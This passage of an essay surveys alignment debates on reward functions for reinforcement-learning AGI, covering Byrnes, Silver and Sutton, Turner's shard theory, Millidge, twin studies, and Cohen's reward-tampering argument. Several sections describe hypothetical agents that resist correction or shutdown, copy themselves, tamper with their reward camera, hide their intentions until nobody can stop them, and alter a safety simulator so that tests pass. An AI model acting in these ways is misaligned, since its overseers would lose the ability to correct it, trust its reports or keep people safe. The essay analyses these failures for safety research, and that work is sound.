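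Byrnes also worries about the incentives that LeCun's list of drives would create. A robot that dislikes hunger (perhaps measured by battery charge) has a reason to make sure that nobody can refuse to recharge it. One that dislikes pain has a reason to gain power over anyone who might hurt it, and a curious one has a reason to escape people who bore it. Removing these drives wouldn't solve the problem, because an agent may need curiosity to learn at all, and ordinary goals such as designing a better solar cell create similar incentives. Treating the robot well wouldn't be enough either. Byrnes compares it to a sociopath, who feels hunger, pain and curiosity but doesn't return kindness for its own sake.

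People have selfish drives too, but most also have drives that make them care about others. LeCun's paper describes in only a few phrases how engineers would build these, so Byrnes had to guess at the details. In his version, workers watch video from the robot's cameras and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby people are feeling joy or are in pain. Engineers train a neural network to predict the ratings, freeze it, and put it in the intrinsic cost module. Byrnes fears that an overly strong sympathy drive could lead a robot to put people on heroin drips. Doing so could also score well on these ratings, since delirious patients who kept thanking the robot could earn it top marks for joy, company and praise.

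In Byrnes's other example, the robot finds that it enjoys films of happy people because they also trigger the frozen network. It starts editing its own films and discovers that certain odd textures trigger the network even more strongly. Engineers trained the network on ordinary scenes, so nobody knows how it will score strange ones, and the robot has an incentive to look for strange ones that score well. The critic has the same weakness when it judges plans unlike any the agent has tried. Because LeCun wants the module to be immutable, further training can't correct the frozen network's errors.

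A commenter on the post replied that LeCun's module would read the agent's internal representation of a scene rather than the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might make the network harder to fool, but said it would make the ratings harder to collect, because people would have to label representations they couldn't understand. He also asked how a frozen module could keep reading a world-model that changed as the agent learned. Another commenter suggested that engineers could take "immutable" to mean very slow to change, with people updating both the module and the world-model between versions. That would keep the two compatible, but it would give up the constant learning that makes this kind of agent attractive.

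### Whether correction comes in time

Silver and Sutton's reply to the paperclip example works only if signs of human concern reach the reward function before the agent has done serious harm. In remarks Byrnes quotes from DeepMind's podcast, Silver said that an agent whose goal was to support human well-being would change course "the moment it starts to create too many paperclips" and cause distress. Byrnes's warning about trial and error also applies, because an agent that planned well and wanted paperclips would work around a change of reward just as it would work around being switched off.

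He also points out that the reward function corrects the value function only after the agent has acted. This works well for baking, where a bad cake leads to a better recipe. It fails if the agent's first bad plan is to copy itself onto other computers or rewrite its reward function, because by the time the correction comes, the agent is out of reach.

One could argue that weaker agents will misbehave first, clumsily enough for people to notice, and that engineers will learn from them how to build safe ones. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (2026), Byrnes accepts for the sake of argument that people will notice these early failures, but disputes that engineers will learn from them how to build safe agents. He describes a program that learned to win at tic-tac-toe on an endless board by asking for moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Engineers can patch such tricks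 because the program has no concept of a world outside the game. But patching only removes opportunities to cheat, and winning remains the program's only goal. An agent acting in the real world would have far more opportunities than engineers could close off.

Byrnes adds that researchers have had ruthless agents to study for decades and still don't know how to make a kind one. This point is less convincing, since he also complains that hardly anyone works on reward functions. If few people have looked for a solution, the lack of one tells us little about how hard it is to find. But his argument that a capable agent would resist correction doesn't depend on that history, and Silver and Sutton's chapter doesn't address it.

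LeCun's defenders could say that Byrnes holds an early sketch to too high a standard, since every part of LeCun's paper leaves details for later. Byrnes anticipates this objection and imagines a scientist who proposes to engineer a new intelligent species, with only a few vague sentences on how to make it care about people. He thinks most readers would want that question settled before the work continued. He warns that if researchers solve everything else first, they could publish a way to build selfish machines before anyone knows how to build friendly ones.

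### What the builders have said since

All three researchers now have companies. Silver left DeepMind and founded Ineffable Intelligence, a London company that aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six “cofounders”* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever made in Europe. Sutton founded Oak Lab in Toronto with his former student Khurram Javed (The Decoder, *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*). Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) describes his design as model-based reinforcement learning in which every part keeps learning. LeCun's company is AMI Labs. In July 2026, Byrnes named all three among those trying to build AGI "in the maximally terrifying way".

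Silver's company plans to skip the training on human text that language models start from. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by two of its investors, Huang and Lin, describes a system that would discover all its knowledge through its own experience, with "no pre-training". On Byrnes's account, such a system would lack the decency that language models pick up by imitation, so its reward would matter more.

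Sutton replied on X the day after Byrnes published his April 2025 post, which links to that reply and to Byrnes's response. The post lists no reply from Silver, and Byrnes's post on LeCun lists none from LeCun. Silver had already conceded some of the difficulty on the podcast, where he said that making such systems safe would take an enormous amount of research and that he didn't want to claim "that we have the answers". Byrnes notes that Silver supports treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, and is frustrated that a researcher who takes the danger seriously has published so little about how to avoid it. He asks Silver to write out a reward function in code so that others can look for flaws.

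Sutton's public remarks suggest a deeper disagreement. In September 2025 he told a conference in Shanghai that fear of AI is "exaggerated" and that some who stoke it benefit from it, according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). In a talk that Byrnes quotes, he asked whether people were projecting their fears onto machines that don't exist yet. Byrnes replies that Sutton willingly reasons about the algorithms of future agents to predict what they will be able to do, and that the same method can predict what they will want.

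Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton also argued at a 2023 event that granting autonomy to advanced AI agents may one day be desirable, and even necessary. If so, a reward function that keeps an agent obedient might be the wrong thing to want. Byrnes answers that people are born with drives they didn't choose, including the drive to love their children, and can still be free. Designers also can't respect an agent's autonomy by leaving its reward function alone, because the function doesn't exist until somebody writes it.

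## The case that learning, not reward code, decides what an agent values

Byrnes disagrees with Silver and Sutton about which reward function to write, but all three expect an agent's aims to come from it. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher who writes online as TurnTrout, challenged the usual version of that expectation in "Reward is not the optimization target" (2022). He thinks reward changes an agent without specifying what it wants. Others have reached related views by studying how people acquire their values. Most accept Byrnes's picture of a learner that starts nearly blank and learns from reward, but think experience and culture determine much of what it comes to value.

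### What reward does to an agent

Textbooks define reinforcement learning as learning to maximize a numerical reward signal. Turner, whose PhD was on reinforcement learning theory, says he used to take this to mean that trained agents want reward. He now calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it would reliably choose reward when it had to choose between reward and finishing its task. He argues that training doesn't normally produce such agents.

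Suppose you go out for pizza with friends and take a bite. The taste triggers reward in your brain, and a process called credit assignment identifies the thoughts and decisions that led to it and makes them more likely in similar situations. These might include the thought that the pizza shop is nearby, or that seeing your friends will be fun. You end up liking pizza and your friends slightly more, but your desire for reward itself doesn't grow, because you weren't thinking about reward. If you had gone in thinking "this will activate my reward circuitry", credit assignment would have strengthened that thought. So reward can become a goal, but only if thoughts about reward already influence the agent's decisions.

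Turner applies this to a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. The presses strengthen the robot's routines for spotting and grabbing trash. If the robot later learns about the button, those routines will still control its actions, so on Turner's account it has no obvious motive to seize the button just to get the signal.

Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, as critics can point out, but Turner answers that it selects just as hard for anything that always accompanies reward. If the goal in every training maze is the only red object, training favors agents that seek red objects. Evolution selected for passing on genes, yet few people make that their aim in life. Critics can also cite mathematical proofs that some algorithms always end up with the best possible policy for their reward function, but these proofs assume more thorough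 exploration than any real agent could survive, since an agent that tried every action at least once would soon kill itself. Turner says that if the proofs applied to people and there were an extremely rewarding drug on the other side of the world, we would all eventually travel there to take it.

He concludes that engineers should stop looking for a reward function that would be safe to maximize and instead work out how to grow good thinking inside the agent.

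Turner's argument fits brain-like AGI less well than it fits the model-free algorithms he wrote about, which strengthen or weaken an agent's tendencies without using a world-model to look ahead. He expected similar conclusions for model-based algorithms. A forum post, *When is reward ever the optimization target*, notes that the pseudonymous writer Gwern disagrees and thinks many reinforcement learning algorithms do aim at reward. Beren Millidge, whom Marblestone names as an ally, agrees with Turner about model-free learning but says that programs that search through possible future moves maximize reward directly.

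Byrnes's design lies between these cases. The agent looks ahead but rates its plans with a learned value function, and each new surprise moves that function closer to the reward function. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes compares this pull to a river flowing toward the sea. Turner is right that the reward function isn't automatically the agent's goal, but in this kind of agent, long experience tends to bring the two closer together.

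In a later essay, Turner withdrew one of his supporting arguments, that an agent can't think about reward early in training. He had compared this to people, who come to value their friends long before they hear that the brain has a reward system. But language models have already read about reward by the time reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen reward-seeking thoughts in them. A brain-like AGI that started out blank would be closer to the human case, where Turner's original reasoning still works.

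### Shard theory

Turner and Quintin Pope built a theory of human values on this mechanism. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Berkeley research center CHAI, describes values as "shards", learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. For example, when your friend smiles, your brain releases reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that came before, such as deciding to meet up or tell a joke. After enough smiles, you have a friendship shard, which pushes you toward your friend's company when the chance arises.

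A person ends up with many shards, formed on different occasions and often in conflict. One might favor staying late at a party while another favors being fresh for work. On this theory, a person's seemingly complicated values are a set of bargains among fairly simple learned influences. *Inner alignment failure is the only process in the known universe*, an essay that adopts Pope's theory, describes a hypothetical version of you who grew up with the innate rewards for scuttling spiders and small fluffy animals swapped. It predicts that the two of you would get on mostly fine and could make deals over your differences. If so, designers might not need to get every reward exactly right.

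The example is an easy test, though. It changes two minor tastes and leaves compassion, guilt and the wish for approval unchanged, so the two versions still have the drives that make people good at bargaining with each other. Swapping the rewards for someone else's joy and for their pain would be a harder test, and Byrnes's argument concerns drives of that kind.

ErisApprentice (2024) makes a different criticism in *Shard Theory*, arguing that the theory resembles conditioning, in which an animal learns a response in a particular setting, and so predicts values that depend heavily on context. But it leaves out top-down influences, such as an adult's general beliefs, which may make a lesson learned in one setting apply in many. Millidge's related complaint is that the important shards are habits of thought rather than action, and he gives language a far larger part in forming them.

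### What genes can't point to

In "Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome", also from 2022, Turner explains why so much would be left to learning, starting with an engineering problem. Suppose you want an AI to value trees and expect it to form a concept of a tree as it learns. Before training, you don't know which parts of its network will hold that concept or in what form, so you can't write code in advance that looks inside and counts the trees it believes exist.

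He then argues that the human genome has the same problem. The cortex probably starts out close to random and each person learns the concept of death, so the genome can't specify where in the brain that concept will be. It therefore can't specify a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening. It also can't directly detect that you are thinking about your family or about cheating on your partner, or that you regard someone as higher in status. It can wire circuits to signals whose location is fixed in advance. Turner's example is a detector for cute faces, wired to cells in the retina, that triggers reward. He concludes that most human values must grow out of simple built-in circuits together with a great deal of learning.

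Genes could rely on the location of learned concepts if those concepts formed in roughly the same places in everyone's brain. Turner replies that people born blind develop a very different cortical layout but still care about others.

He first put the chance of evolution having found some workaround below 4%, raised it to about 8% after talking to another researcher, and lowered it to 3% in August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30% because of gradient routing, a new training technique that offers coarse control over where in a network learning takes place. If engineers can steer concepts toward known places in a network, the genome might be able to do the same in the brain.

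Byrnes agrees with Turner that learned concepts have no fixed location in the brain, but he thinks the genome can shape how we feel about them without locating them. In his account, crude built-in detectors for things like faces and voices train a circuit that later responds to the mere thought of a person. Turner's argument is strong against the idea that the genome contains a list of adult values, but much weaker against the idea that it contains a few rules that reliably lead to them. Byrnes wants engineers to write rules like that.

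### Morality learned from other people

In *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), Beren Millidge puts more weight on culture than Turner does. He thinks human values are mainly concepts that people learn through language and then come to feel strongly about. The language areas of the cortex learn by prediction, much as a language model does. Because people constantly talk about right and wrong, a child's world-model soon contains clear concepts such as fairness and a good sense of what other people will condemn.

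Reward then becomes associated with these concepts. Children receive praise for some actions and scolding for others, and they repeatedly hear approved behavior described with words like "good" that already feel positive. The feeling also spreads between related ideas. Millidge thinks propaganda works this way, since hearing two ideas together often enough can make the second feel as good as the first. He adds that the cortex sends signals to the brain areas that release dopamine, so learned ideas can affect the rewards a person later learns from. This explains why a real snake frightens us and a photograph of one usually doesn't.

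In his view, culture has this much room because innate rewards leave so much undecided. Hunger and cold are strong motives, but they give little guidance to a well-fed person in a rich country, who mostly does what their culture suggests a person like them should do. Byrnes disagreed, replying to the essay that someone who is warm and fed still wants to impress their friends, and that this drive is as innate as hunger.

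Millidge says he disagrees with Byrnes most about which part of the brain to study. Byrnes studies reward circuits deep in the brain, while Millidge would study the cortex's learned sense of what is valuable. He thinks engineers needn't copy the deep circuits, and could train an AGI on what people say is right rather than on how they behave. As early evidence, he noted that ChatGPT would at the time write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refuse to write one about Donald Trump. He doubted that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on such songs, and guessed that it had applied a general political attitude to a new case. The example suggests that a model can learn a preference about a concept and apply it more widely, though this preference was partisan and OpenAI may not have wanted it.

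A commenter on *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* made much the same case from history. The commenter wrote that for most of the past almost nobody objected to slavery, even among people who saw slaves suffer every day. The commenter added that utilitarianism, which counts everyone's welfare equally, was foreign to earlier moral feeling, but some people now feel its demands deeply because they have spent enough time with the idea. The commenter would rather be ruled by something with the morality of Claude Opus, an Anthropic language model, than by a randomly chosen human.

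Enslaved people objected to slavery all along, and Gregory of Nyssa preached against owning slaves in the fourth century. But attitudes to slavery changed enormously within a few centuries, far too fast for genetic change to explain, so we can't predict people's moral views from innate drives alone.

Byrnes agrees that callous indifference is common, and says it needs no explanation because a learning algorithm produces it when nothing rewards caring. He thinks people absorb culture because innate drives make them want to, and that they most readily copy people they admire. New moral movements draw on feelings people already have, such as compassion in the case of concern for distant strangers, and other innate feelings in the case of xenophobia. No movement has formed around whether trees should have an even number of leaves, because people have no innate feelings about it. On his account,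 an AGI without social drives could learn the whole history of moral argument without coming to care about any of it.

These positions are compatible for human beings. Culture could select among innate feelings and extend them to new cases, which would explain why moral views vary so much and why some never appear. Much of the disagreement about machines depends on which kind of machine is meant. Byrnes told Millidge that he would agree with him, and would probably stop studying the hypothalamus, if he expected AGI to be a language model with further training. Millidge answered that language models already exist and are so useful that almost any AGI will contain one as part of its world-model, so human moral concepts will be there for a reward function to use. Millidge's case is good for such a hybrid, provided that reward attaches to the right concepts. It is much weaker for a machine that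 starts blank and never learns by imitation.

### Bringing up an agent

If values grow out of experience, aligning an agent looks more like raising a child than writing a program. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Pope for the podcast AXRP (2023), described shard theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime. Similarly, Turner would keep the robot's reward button out of its reach until the robot could foresee what pressing it would do, which he compares to keeping cocaine out of a baby's crib.

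Byrnes answers that children who move away drop the habits they learned at home. A commenter defending Millidge replied that someone who moves from a religious town to a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer wins approval, but that being nice to people still does. People who have lived in several communities also tend to develop a more general morality, so values from a varied upbringing might last better than those from a sheltered one. This is plausible for people, who need each other wherever they live, but an AGI that no longer needed anyone's approval might find that being nice was no longer useful.

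Byrnes also has evidence from twins and adopted children about how much upbringing matters. He believes both that people learn their goals from reward during their lives and that parents have little effect on adult personality, as he wrote in *Heritability, Behaviorism, and Within-Lifetime RL*.

### Twins and adopted children

The heritability of a trait is the share of its variation in a population that comes from genetic differences. Researchers often estimate it by comparing identical twins, who have almost the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share about half of the genes that vary. The standard method divides the variation into genetic effects (A), the effects of growing up in the same family (C), and everything else (E), including luck and measurement error. Let m be the correlation between identical twins and f the correlation between fraternal twins:

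m = A + C

f = A/2 + C

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives A = 2(m − f), so C = 2f − m and E = 1 − m. If identical twins correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins at 0.25, then A is 0.5, C is 0 and E is 0.5.

Real results are close to this. In *Heritability*, a review of the field, Byrnes reports that studies of adults in developed countries generally attribute about half the variation to genes, about half to E, and almost none to the shared family. Adoption studies often agree about the family. Knowing that a child's adoptive parents divorced or had drug problems does little to predict whether the child will grow up anxious or happy. The psychologist Stewart-Williams puts the average heritability of intelligence at about 50%, and estimates for personality start at around 30%. He says genes also influence political attitudes and religiosity, which are closer to what people mean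 by values. Adopted children resemble their biological parents more than their adoptive ones.

The method overestimates A if parents treat identical twins more alike because they are identical, although studies of twins whose parents were mistaken about their type suggest that this isn't a large problem. Genes may also act in combination. Fraternal twins share about half their genes but only about a quarter of any particular pairs of genes, so their resemblance can fall well below half that of identical twins. With m at 0.5 and f at 0.15, the formulas give an A of 0.7 and a C of −0.2, but a share of variation can't be negative. Byrnes suspects that such combinations matter a great deal for personality, and trusts adoption studies more for estimating the effect of families. Eric Turkheimer, in *Missing Heritability Revisited*, warns against treating heritability as a fixed biological quantity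 that only needs to be measured more exactly.

*The heritability of human values*, by the psychologist Geoffrey Miller, uses behavior genetics to criticize shard theory. One commenter replied that innate reward circuitry might take thousands of lines of pseudocode to describe, while everything an adult likes might take millions or billions. If so, genes could influence what people learn without specifying it, and a small difference in the strength of a drive could produce a lasting difference in personality.

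These studies, however, are indirect evidence about reward code. They measure differences between people, so they can miss what people have in common. Genes give us two arms, but the number of arms has low heritability because most of the variation comes from accidents. If nearly everyone had the same circuit for compassion, it could matter enormously and still explain little of the differences between people. Genes also influence people in ways that don't involve reward. Turkheimer repeats an example from the sociologist Christopher Jencks, in which a society neglects red-haired children and their IQ scores suffer, so the genes for red hair look like genes for low IQ. A reader of Byrnes's review suggested that we may not inherit a fear of snakes, only a tendency to pay them extra attention, which gives us more chances to learn to fear them.

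Raymond Chan and colleagues provide more direct evidence by comparing reward-circuit activity in identical and fraternal twins from a Chinese registry. The Association for Psychological Science's *Genetic Variation Contributes to Individual Differences in Pleasure* reports that genes account for some of the difference in how people experience pleasure. This supports the idea that innate reward settings vary, but doesn't show how they affect what people come to value.

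The near-zero figure for families also covers only ordinary families. The studies mostly leave out extreme poverty, and twins in the same study grow up in the same country and decade. The studies therefore can't detect the effect of a culture that both twins share, so they don't count against Millidge, whose best example is a change between centuries. They also don't show that an upbringing as strange as an AGI's would have little effect. They do count against the hope that ordinary good parenting would be enough to settle a machine's character.

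### What designers would have to control

Two agents with identical code can come to want different things, as the update rule from the solar-cell laboratory shows. Suppose two copies of the agent can each make a cell by recipe A, which earns a reward of 1, or recipe B, which earns 3, and no further reward follows either one. Both recipes start with a value of 0, the learning rate is 0.1, and each agent always picks the recipe it values more, with the first pick made at random. An agent that starts with A raises A's value to 0.1. Since B's value is still 0, the agent keeps making A, and A's value approaches 1. An agent that starts with B keeps making B and ends up valuing it at nearly 3. The code rewards B three times as much as A, but each agent ends up wanting the recipe it happened to try first.

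If engineers make the first agent try B, the value of B rises to 0.3, then 0.57, 0.81 and 1.03. After four tries, B's value is higher than A's, and the agent keeps choosing B without being made to. So the reward code can still determine what the agent values if the agent has the right experiences, and engineers who control those experiences have a second way to shape its values. Turner's side expects real agents to miss many of these corrective experiences. Byrnes thinks agents could even avoid them on purpose, as he avoids cigarettes so as not to become addicted, which might let an AGI protect the values it acquired early.

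Designers would then have to choose what the agent learns about, which rewarded experiences come first, and whom it spends time with, as well as write the reward code. Byrnes considers the dependence on order a minor danger compared with an agent that exploits its reward function, but he admits that it makes the outcome harder to predict. The desires an AGI acquires first could depend on its training environment, or even on the random numbers used to initialize its network. If an agent's desires closely matched its reward code, engineers could at least read the code and ask which plans it would rate highly.

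## The case that no reward function will hold a superhuman agent

Silver and Sutton hope to correct reward functions as they go, and Byrnes hopes that somebody will find a good one. More pessimistic researchers think every reward function would fail to align an agent far more capable than people. Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne expect such an agent to seize the machinery that delivers its reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expect it to end up wanting things that have little to do with its reward.

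### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne published "Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward" in AI Magazine in 2022. Cohen went through the argument in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. It makes six assumptions about a very advanced agent that learns from reward:

1. The agent can think up explanations of where its reward comes from at least as well as a person could.
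2. It plans rationally when it is unsure, so it will go to some trouble to get useful information.
3. It doesn't start out heavily biased toward the explanation its designers had in mind.
4. It can test the explanations cheaply.
5. Some course of action open to it would let it take over the world.
6. If it is possible to win a contest, a much more capable agent will probably beat a less capable one.

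In Cohen's example, the designers have a magic box that displays a number from 0 to 1, showing how good the world is as a fraction of how good it could be. The box is never wrong, so nobody can blame a bad outcome on a badly chosen goal. A camera points at the box, software reads the number from the image, and the agent receives that number as its reward.

Over time, the agent looks for an explanation of its rewards and finds two that fit equally well. The reward could be the number on the box or the number the camera sees. Nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, so the agent can't tell from experience which is right. But it can test this by holding a piece of paper in front of the camera. If the box shows 0.6, the paper shows 0.9 and a reward of 0.9 arrives, then the reward follows the camera. The agent now gets the most reward by making sure the camera always sees a 1, whatever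 happens to the world.

If the agent just taped up a piece of paper, people would notice and switch it off, so an agent that cared about long-term reward would avoid doing anything suspicious until nobody could stop it. Even then, it would have reasons to gather resources. Cohen points out that a comet might hit the camera, and that the agent would gain by raising its chance of perfect reward for the next million years from 99.9999% to 99.99999%. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the result as a competition for energy that would leave people with none for growing food.

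One of the podcast's hosts suggested showing the agent the paper trick during training and telling it that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could keep the camera explanation with a small change, such as "the reward is what the camera sees unless someone presses the cancel button". He thought enough such complications might make the explanation too elaborate for the agent to consider, and said he would like people to study the idea.

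Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that a more careful designer could avoid the problem. In his example, the designers measure exactly what they want, but the plan fails because the measurement has to reach the agent through something physical. A brain-like AGI would not need a camera to receive its reward if the reward code ran on the same computer, but the code would still have to store its result somewhere, and the agent might learn to change it.

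### Where the assumptions could fail

Turner would object that the agent needn't aim at reward. Cohen answers by imagining an agent that has to play one unfamiliar video game after another. To do well, it must watch the score to learn what counts as success in each game, and it could interfere with anything it watches. He accepts that a chess program may "just want to win at chess", but says his third assumption fails in that case. For a chess program, the idea that a computer on Earth is judging its games is far more complicated than the idea that winning brings reward. An agent that already had to understand cameras and computers for its work would find the camera explanation only slightly more complicated than the other.

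In the slides of a 2026 talk, de Font Reaulx makes a different objection by comparing reward to eyesight. Light on the retina is evidence of how far away an object is, and someone who discovers an optical illusion stops trusting that evidence. Likewise, an agent that knew it had produced its own reward could treat the reward as misleading. It might hold up the paper, receive 0.9 and conclude only that the camera is easy to fool. But it could reach that conclusion only if it already cared about something beyond the signal, which Cohen's third assumption makes unlikely. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) proposed designs that would give an agent no incentive to tamper, so Hutter has worked on both the problem and possible solutions.

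The podcast's hosts doubted that an agent could take over the world, since large groups of people have tried and failed, and suggested that rival AIs might restrain one another. Cohen replied that two equally capable agents would do better by cooperating, because each could secure its own reward with little harm to the other, and both would benefit from a defense against comets.

Cohen has also designed agents to violate his assumptions. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory*, a 2021 paper by Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Hutter, describes an agent sealed in a room with a human operator. It cares only about the reward it will receive before the door opens, so it would gain nothing by arranging events outside. The operator later leaves and shares what they learned. In the interview, Cohen suggested the simpler measure of making an agent care only about the next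 hour, so that experiments would use up too much of that hour. He warned that the agent might still try to break the clock.

These designs show that his argument doesn't rule out every reward function. The argument applies to agents that plan far ahead and act freely in the world, as Silver, Sutton and Byrnes all expect future agents to do. A sealed agent would be less useful because it could help people only through what its operator understood.

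The argument is weaker for Byrnes's design, in which a learned value function picks the plans. Byrnes notes that many people refuse a highly addictive drug although their reward circuits would favor it, and that some alcoholics take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant. An agent that already cared about the box could refuse to hold up the paper for the same reason. But designers would first have to get the agent to care about the box, and the agent might protect mistaken values just as firmly.

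If Cohen is right, good behavior during training would be poor evidence of safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which Cohen co-wrote, argues that even the prospect of later tampering with its reward gives an agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people now. Until it was ready to tamper, it might earn reward in the intended way only to avoid suspicion.

### What evolution got

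In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares begin their case with natural selection, which has already produced intelligent minds. It favored whatever left the most copies of an animal's genes, but it produced people who want sex, good food and friends, and who use contraception. These wants led to children in the conditions where they evolved, but did so less reliably once conditions changed.

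By analogy, training on reward favors any set of wants that earns reward in training. Many different sets would earn it, and engineers can't choose which one they get. The differences might show only once the agent was capable enough to have options it lacked in training. On this view, a better reward function would help little, because the agent wouldn't end up wanting what the function measures.

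Cohen, though also a pessimist, doubts the analogy. He told Hear This Idea that evolution is slow and crude, and can respond only to what has actually happened. It hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks, for example. Engineers with a good model of the world could train an agent on imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred, to keep its behavior closer to what earns reward. If he is right, better training would weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument but strengthen his own, because an agent that tracked reward more closely would have more reason to seize control of its reward signal.

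Byrnes replies that the analogy has an extra step, since programmers would write an AGI's drives directly. When a couple use contraception, they get what their drives reward, so learning within their lifetimes has fit their behavior well to those drives. The mismatch is between the drives and the spread of genes, and evolution produced it by rewarding sex, which usually led to children, instead of rewarding children alone. Programmers could make the same kind of mistake by rewarding something that only usually goes with what they want, but they could at least see the reward function they had written.

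Byrnes adds that a brain-like AGI would keep learning from reward as it acted. Evolution, by contrast, can take many generations to respond to something like contraception. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he therefore argues that a gap between an agent's learned values and its reward function matters mainly when the agent does something irreversible or deliberately avoids an experience that would change its values. But constant learning is also risky, because an AGI that meant well one month might have different motives the next, after new ideas had changed how it thought about the world.

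Byrnes is still pessimistic, and calls it "bizarrely over-optimistic" to put the chance of catastrophe at 50% or less. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about whether researchers have a realistic way to make progress.

### Wants that aren't about the future

Byrnes and Yudkowsky may also disagree about what a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, could want. Byrnes calls a preference consequentialist if it concerns only how the world ends up after a plan is finished, usually long after. A person can also care about what happens along the way, for example by wanting to be a good friend. Byrnes expects a superintelligence to have some consequentialist preferences, because agents need them to accomplish ambitious things, but he thinks it could have other kinds too. He originally wrote that Yudkowsky expects it to have only consequentialist ones. After a commenter called this a misreading,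 Byrnes added a note saying that he might be wrong about Yudkowsky's view.

*Reward Function Design* discusses Yudkowsky's example of a restaurant customer who pays a cent to swap an onion pizza for a pineapple one, another cent to swap that for mushroom, and another to go back to pineapple, and continues in circles. Yudkowsky uses this to show that inconsistent preferences waste money, and that an agent with preferences about future states should act as if it were maximizing a single quantity. Byrnes points out that the customer might not care about pizza and might enjoy making the waiter run back and forth. The customer would then be buying cheap entertainment, which isn't irrational. An agent can therefore be clever and consistent without caring only about results.

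Byrnes considers three reasons why a superintelligence might still end up caring only about results. The first is that ruthless AIs would outcompete less ruthless ones. Byrnes replies that an AI needn't be perfectly ruthless to win, since a million fast copies of the mathematician John von Neumann could probably stop any rival AI from appearing.

The second argument is that an AI that thought hard about its goals would come to treat its other preferences as obstacles. Byrnes objects that an AI would apply its intelligence only to what it wanted, whereas people often imagine "optimization pressure" as an outside force. Someone who sincerely wants to be a good friend uses their intelligence to be one, not to look for loopholes in the rules of friendship.

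A commenter objected that an AI that merely disliked committing murder might build a successor without that dislike, much as someone disgusted by insects is happy to let someone else pick them up. Byrnes answered that people have a sense of responsibility that covers such cases, since a person who builds a robot to kill you is still a bad friend. He conceded that this sense might have loopholes or fail under closer thought. The objection is serious because an AI that could improve itself would probably design successors often.

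The third reason is that training favors agents that earn more reward, and those that earn the most may be the ones that pursue it deliberately. Byrnes thinks this is a real danger with the usual behavior-based rewards. He hopes that thought-based rewards, which he believes give people compassion and respect for norms, would avoid it. So part of his dispute with the pessimists depends on a kind of reward function that nobody has yet worked out.

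Byrnes also thinks the range of acceptable motives to aim for is wider than Yudkowsky believes. If an AI cared only about how the future turned out, and would control it forever, its designers would have to get its idea of a good future almost exactly right. An AI with other kinds of motive might instead set up a "Long Reflection", in which people would take their time deciding what to do, and then accept their decision. Or it might gain power and hand it to a person or institution. Byrnes admits that handing over power could lead to permanent dictatorship, though perhaps not extinction, so few people would choose some of the easier targets. He also doubts that "goodness of the future" is precise enough for anyone to hit or miss exactly.

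### One number, pushed to the limit

A plainer objection to any reward function is that a very capable agent trying hard to increase one number will find extreme ways to do it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) states this as a theorem. Its example is an AI that maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for reducing outages and passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the AI loosens the limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests, and risks a catastrophic blackout. Designers could forbid both tricks, but there would be too many others to list. An AI that acted at random would do little damage, because getting dangerous changes accepted takes skill.

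The theorem gives a minimum for the amount of information, I, measured in bits, that a safe reward function must contain about what its designers really want:

I ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome if it tried, averaged over the situations it might face and taken for the easiest outcome. D depends on t, the lowest level of performance that counts as safe, and on u, roughly how well things would go if the agent pursued an unrelated goal:

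D = t log₂(t/u) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − u))

If t is 0.5 and u is 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, I is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which designers could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the true figure to be far larger. They treat an outcome as the whole record of what the agent will observe, which might take terabytes to describe. They also think designers would need to specify millions or billions of outcomes in case some proved unattainable.

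The size of the requirement depends on how rare acceptable futures are, which nobody has measured. The theorem also assumes that knowing the worth of one outcome reveals nothing about the worth of any other. But a short rule such as "other people's suffering is bad" gives information about many outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version in which outcomes fall into groups of equal worth, but the worth of one group still reveals nothing about the worth of another. Both versions cover only rewards that are fixed in advance and depend only on outcomes, so they don't apply directly to Byrnes's thought-based rewards. Marklund and colleagues suggest having the AI keep learning what people prefer, as Silver and Sutton also propose.

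Their other suggestion is to limit the agent's capabilities. They prove that, under certain conditions, an agent kept close to harmless default behavior can do better than the default, even if its reward function contains little information. Byrnes thinks such mild training works for language models because they get most of their abilities from human text. A brain-like AGI would have to learn all of its behavior from reward, so mild training would leave it unable to do much.

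A reader of Byrnes's proposal informally made the same objection, that no single number, however cleverly designed, seemed like a stable target for a very capable agent to maximize. Byrnes agrees that long training pushes an agent toward exploiting every error in its reward function, but he again points out that some people turn out well.

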